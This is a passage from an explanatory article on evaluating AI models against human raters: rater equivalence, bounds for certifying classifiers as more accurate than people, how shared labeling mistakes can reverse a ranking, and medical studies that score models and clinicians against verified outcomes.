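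The team formed every pair and group of three from the eight assistants. For each statement, it checked whether GPT-4's rating or the group's average was closer to the average of the remaining assistants.

| Opponent | Questions on which GPT-4 was closer more often |
|---|---|
| One person | 4 of 4 |
| Average of two people | 3 of 4 |
| Average of three people | 0 of 4 |

These are overall win rates, so GPT-4 still lost to single raters on some statements. By this count, it was worth between two and three raters on three of the questions, and between one and two on whether a statement gave examples. The first row alone would have shown a clear win for the model.

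GPT-4 would probably have done better with a simple correction for its rating bias. Its average ratings were 0.64 points lower than people's for examples and 0.42 lower for new ideas, and 0.24 and 0.31 points higher on the other two questions. It lost to pairs on examples, where the bias was largest. The panels might also have done better with something other than plain averages. With only 30 statements, and with each assistant in seven pairs, the results are too uncertain to distinguish a model worth 1.8 raters from one worth 2.2.

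Gelauff and colleagues still considered GPT-4 a reasonable choice, because three raters would cost too much for most events. Using GPT-4 to rate a 45-minute discussion cost less than $4, and they estimated that even one rater at California's minimum wage would cost about four times as much.

In a newer study, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people in China to rate how well ten kinds of advertisement would fit at 31 points in chatbot answers. GPT-5's ratings correlated more closely with the group's average than 29 of the 36 people's ratings did, but its rater equivalence was only about two. GPT-4 showed a similar contrast in the chatbot safety study.

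Xu and colleagues scored against the group's average instead of against one person at a time. As explained earlier, this shouldn't matter much for correlations. Their correlation of 0.66 and equivalence of two raters would imply a correlation of about 0.28 between individual raters, so an ordinary participant was easy to beat.

They also found that averaging several models' ratings helped only a little, while adding people to a panel helped a lot. So five similar models, each worth two raters, won't be worth ten raters when averaged.

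### What the number depends on

The method needs many ratings per item. With three ratings, the largest panel has two members, so a model that beats it can only be shown to be worth at least two raters. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that collecting several ratings of each item greatly increases the cost of labeling it. Scoring against one rater at a time helps, because it leaves all the other ratings for the panel. The additive model can estimate a larger panel's score from two ratings per item, but only if its assumptions hold.

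Large values are uncertain even with many ratings, because the curve flattens as raters are added. When ρ is 0.26, a second rater raises a panel's correlation with the group mean by 0.13, but an eighth raises it by less than 0.02. A small error in the model's score can then change the result by several raters. This is why Resnick and colleagues report a wide range of uncertainty for the 7.63. They also show that estimates from few items tend to be too high. Most decisions depend on whether a model is worth more or less than one, two or three raters, where the curve is steeper.

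The method also treats raters as interchangeable. Suppose half of a pool are careful, with a deviation variance of 0.5, and half are careless, with a variance of 3.5. The average variance is 2, so a model with an error variance of 0.5 is as accurate as the plain average of four randomly chosen raters, but no better than one careful rater. A team that knows which raters are careful would be wrong to replace one of them on the grounds that the model is "worth four people".

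As with AltRA-Test, a good result for the whole pool can hide a poor result for a minority within it. Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating rater equivalence separately for each group, which requires enough ratings from every group.

Careless labels in the reference are also a problem. The proof that single-rater scores are unbiased assumes that every label reflects what the rater thinks. If some labels are slips, a model's score partly measures how well it predicts mistaken clicks. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge this but leave open when it would change the ranking of classifiers.

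The most serious limitation is that rater equivalence depends on the rater pool as much as on the model. Under the additive model, a model that correlates at 0.8 with the group mean is worth 1.8 raters when ρ is 0.5. If the raters' deviation variance triples while the items and the model stay the same, ρ falls to 0.25 and the model is worth 5.3 raters. Resnick and colleagues consider this a strength, because a model deserves more credit on a task that people find hard. That is reasonable when the difficulty lies in the task, but hiring hurried crowdworkers also raises the deviation variance, so a developer could triple a model's rater equivalence by collecting worse ratings.

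Better raters can provide a check. Resnick and colleagues suggest scoring a panel of amateurs on how well it predicts an individual expert's ratings, then finding how many experts would predict another expert equally well. The same comparison can be applied to a model. If the model is worth five crowdworkers at predicting other crowdworkers but only half an expert at predicting experts, it has mostly learned what crowdworkers tend to say.

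## Tasks with a true answer that nobody has recorded

A growth is malignant or benign whether or not anybody has tested it. On questions like this, individual raters and their majority vote can both be wrong. If nobody has recorded the true answers, researchers have only the raters' labels and the model's, so they can't directly calculate the accuracy of either.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a way to show from the labels alone that a model is more accurate than the average rater. They calculate an upper bound on the average rater's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is higher than the rater's upper bound, the model must be more accurate.

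### The ceiling and the floor

The ceiling comes from how often raters agree with one another. Two raters who are both right give the same label, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that a rater is at least as likely to be right when another rater is right, which makes sense because easy items are easy for everyone. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time are then both right at least 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Working backward from their agreement gives

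average rater's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between two raters)

This is guaranteed only if the raters are equally accurate. A stricter version also counts each rater's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the ceiling. If A is the average agreement between pairs of the K raters, the strict ceiling is √(A + (1 − A)/K).

The floor comes from the majority label:

model's accuracy ≥ model's agreement with the majority label

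The assumption here is that, on items the majority got wrong, the model gives the true answer at least as often as it repeats the majority's mistake. Every mistake that counts as a match is then offset by a correct answer that counts as a mismatch. In the version published at ICLR in 2023, Xu and colleagues call this assumption "rather mild" because even random guessing satisfies it.

Suppose pairs of raters in a group of five agree on 81% of the items on average, and a model matches the group's majority label on 93%. The average rater's accuracy is then at most 90%, or 92% in the strict version, and the model's is at least 93%. The model is therefore more accurate by at least 3 percentage points, or 1 in the strict version.

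Both agreement figures come from a limited number of items, so Xu and colleagues also calculate a confidence score. They lower the floor by an allowance t₁ and add an allowance t₂ to the average agreement, choosing the two so that the floor and the ceiling just meet. With N items,

confidence = 1 − exp(−2Nt₁²) − exp(−2Nt₂²)

In the example, allowances of 0.019 and 0.020 close the gap between 93% and 90%. With 5,000 items, the confidence is about 95%. With 1,000 items, even the best allowances give only about 14%, because the formula makes no assumptions about how the data vary, which makes it very conservative. The score covers only sampling error, and a high value doesn't make the two assumptions more likely.

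### The 2021 results

Xu and colleagues applied the method to two well-known language benchmarks. One involves judging whether a sentence is positive or negative and has 1,821 test items with three raters each. The other involves judging whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and has 10,000 items with five raters each.

| Task | Ceiling for the average rater | Model | Floor for the model | Confidence |
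|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.9% | BERT-large | 94.9% | none |
| Sentiment | 93.9% | StructBERT | 97.1% | 62% |
| Inference | 87.9% | OpenAI's 2018 language model | 89.9% | 93% |
| Inference | 87.9% | SemBERT | 91.9% | 99.99% |

Only StructBERT and SemBERT also cleared the strict ceilings of 96.0% and 90.4%. On a harder, five-level version of the sentiment task, the best model's floor was 59.1%, below the ceiling of 66.0%.

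These models are now of historical interest, and the tasks may not have a single true answer. In the *VariErr NLI* study described earlier, raters of similar statement pairs still disagreed after withdrawing the labels they considered mistakes.

The team also tested the method where it knew the true answers. Ten crowdworkers picked the most common color in each of 100 images of colored shapes, then the most common shape in each of another 100. They were right 84% of the time on colors and 54% on shapes. The ceiling and the floor were both correct in these tests. When the crowd's combined label for shapes was wrong, the weaker of two models was right 58% of the time and the stronger one 89%.

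But this test does not cover the hardest case, in which models learn from crowdworkers' labels and can pick up the crowdworkers' mistakes. The models here learned from computer-generated images instead.

### What 90% agreement can mean

Resnick and colleagues give an example of why shared mistakes matter. Half the items are truly positive, and the human labels are right on 90% of both the positive and the negative items. A classifier that is always right will agree with these labels 90% of the time. But so will a classifier that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats every mistake in the labels and is also wrong on another 10% of the items.

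For questions with two possible answers, the relationship is

accuracy = agreement + e × (2s − 1)

where e is the share of items with a wrong human label and s is the share of those items on which the model gives the true answer. In the example, e is 0.10 and agreement is 0.90.

| On items with a wrong human label, the model is right | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| never (s = 0) | 80% |
| half the time (s = 0.5) | 90% |
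| always (s = 1) | 100% |

The human labels aren't enough to determine s, because that requires knowing which labels are wrong. The floor that Xu and colleagues propose amounts to assuming that s is at least 0.5. Random guessing meets that condition, but a model that has learned the raters' mistakes does worse than chance on the mislabeled items.

If the model and the raters make unrelated mistakes, agreement can instead be much lower than accuracy. In another example from Resnick and colleagues, raters are right on 80% of positive items and 70% of negative ones. A classifier that is right 99% of the time then agrees with a single rater only 74% of the time, and with the majority of five 88% of the time. An older correction for this assumes that the mistakes are unrelated, which Resnick and colleagues consider generally unsafe. In the 90% example, it would put the classifier's accuracy at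 100%, even if the true figure was 80%.

### Certifying a model that is worse than the raters

When raters make the same mistakes, a comparison between a model and the raters can favor the wrong side with high confidence. Suppose 80% of items are easy, and each of five raters gets them right 97% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and each rater gets them right only 30% of the time. The model has learned to give the more popular label for each item.

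| | Bound calculated from the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average rater | at most 93.2% | 83.6% |
| Model | at least 96.7% | 80.0% |

The method gives the model a lead of at least 3.5 points, but the model actually trails by 3.6. With 10,000 items, the confidence score would be above 99.9%. The ceiling is correct, but the floor fails because the model almost never gives the true answer when the majority is wrong. As in earlier examples, recruiting more raters would make this worse by pushing the floor toward 100%.

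A model trained on labels from similar raters is likely to learn some of their shared mistakes. Random slips follow no pattern, so training on many labels tends to cancel them out. But when most raters make the same mistake on the same kind of item, the model can learn that pattern.

Models can also do poorly on the same items as people without copying them. For *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers to diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs. All 25 failed on the same images more often than chance would explain. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every classifier had got right.

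On the difficult images, the dermatologists' majority diagnosis had a kappa of only 0.08 with the recorded diagnosis, compared with 0.61 on the others, so majority voting did little to correct their errors. Blurred or otherwise poor photographs explain some of the difficulty, and a few of the recorded diagnoses may themselves be wrong. The floor would fail if the dermatologists and the classifiers chose the same wrong diagnosis, but the kappas don't show whether they did.

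### A panel can put two models in the wrong order

In the earlier examples, a majority vote reversed the ranking of two classifiers on questions with no right answer. Resnick and colleagues prove that this can also happen when there is a right answer. In their example, the true answer is always the one most people in the whole pool would give, and there are three kinds of item.

| Share of items | Raters who are right | First model is right | Second model is right |
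|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| 40% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 40% | 54% | 80% | 50% |

The first model is 10 points more accurate overall, but a panel of three puts the second one slightly ahead:

| Reference | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| One rater | 61.5% | 61.4% |
| Majority of three raters | 63.1% | 63.3% |

The third kind of item contributes most to the first model's lead, but people do barely better than chance on it. The majority answer of three people is right on only 56% of those items, so scoring against it gives the first model little credit for its correct answers. On the second kind, where the second model is better, the majority of three is right 97% of the time. Scoring against a panel of three or five ranks the two models in the wrong order, and a panel of seven is enough to rank them correctly.

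Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed differences are small. Scoring against one rater at a time gives the right order here, but by less than a tenth of a point, and they don't claim it always would. In practice, it matters more that a 10-point difference in accuracy can almost disappear when the reference is a small panel.

### Getting the true answers

Researchers can settle such cases by finding the true answers for at least some items. Resnick and colleagues mention biopsies, surgery and long-term follow-up for tumors, actual outcomes for forecasts, and investigations for suspected fraud. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to check their assumptions.

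To learn whether a model or a rater is more accurate, researchers need to check only the items on which the two disagree, since on the rest they are both right or both wrong. If they disagree on 120 of 1,000 items, and the model is right on 70 of those and the rater on the other 50, the model leads by 20 items, or 2 percentage points. To estimate how accurate either one is, researchers need to check a random sample of all the items, because both may be wrong on some of the items where they agree.

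If no test exists, experts can adjudicate a subset. However, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that an adjudicator's label is just another expert's opinion, and a different adjudicator might have chosen a different label.

### Do models keep their lead?

The most direct check would be to take a model that beat individual raters on a consensus label and score both the model and the raters against verified answers for the same items. Several recent studies come close to this.

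One claim that needs such a check comes from *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025), which reported that a commercial program did better than the median radiologist on X-rays of dogs and cats. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) object in a commentary that the reference was a majority opinion that included the program's own vote. Nobody had compared that reference with surgery, pathology or later outcomes. Also, 84% of the findings were normal, so a program that always answered "normal" could have scored 84%.

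Elangovan and colleagues come closest to a recheck, using chest X-rays labeled by five radiologists. They scored models and three other radiologists against the majority label, and grouped the X-rays by how much the original five agreed. When the five split three to two on whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a pacemaker, the models had an average F1 of 0.76 and the three other radiologists 0.72. When all five agreed, the three radiologists scored 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 22 points lower.

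The models' lead therefore appeared only where the reference was least reliable. For support devices, this is good evidence against the lead, because the devices are usually easy to see and five radiologists are unlikely to all be wrong about one. Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence for subtler conditions, which all five might miss.

*Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (2026) compared both against biopsy results on 100 mammography cases. Radiologists were right in 72% of the cases and ChatGPT-5.2 in 62%. ChatGPT-5.2 caught 58 of the 61 cancers, compared with the radiologists' 50, but it called 35 of the 39 benign cases cancer. Calling every case cancer would have been right 61% of the time. All the patients had been referred for biopsy, so the result may not apply to routine screening.

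In other studies, models did better than people when both were scored against a reference that didn't depend on raters' votes. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Classification of Spitz Tumors* (2025) compared a model with four pathologists at predicting the genetic change behind a type of skin tumor, a change that a laboratory test can identify. The model was right 52% of the time and the pathologists 35% on average, though the model's lead over each individual pathologist wasn't statistically significant.

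For emotions, the closest thing to a true answer is the writer's own account, which the GoEmotions dataset lacks. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) used writers' own labels for their posts and found that language models had higher F1 scores than human raters for most emotions. This makes it less likely that models' success at labeling emotions is only an effect of averaging. But neither the models nor the raters did well, with kappas between 0 and 0.45, and people did better than models in the small *AttuneBench* pilot described earlier.

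A full recheck could build on the design of *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* (De Luca, Menna and colleagues, 2026). The study compared ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses of 90 eye lesions with laboratory results and, separately, with the consensus of three specialists who hadn't seen those results. ChatGPT-4o correctly distinguished cancerous and precancerous lesions from benign ones 79% of the time, and its kappa with the consensus was 0.58. Scoring each specialist against both the consensus and the laboratory results would show whether a model that beat the specialists on the first also beat them on the second. Checking the lesions that the consensus got wrong would show how often the model made the same mistakes as the specialists.
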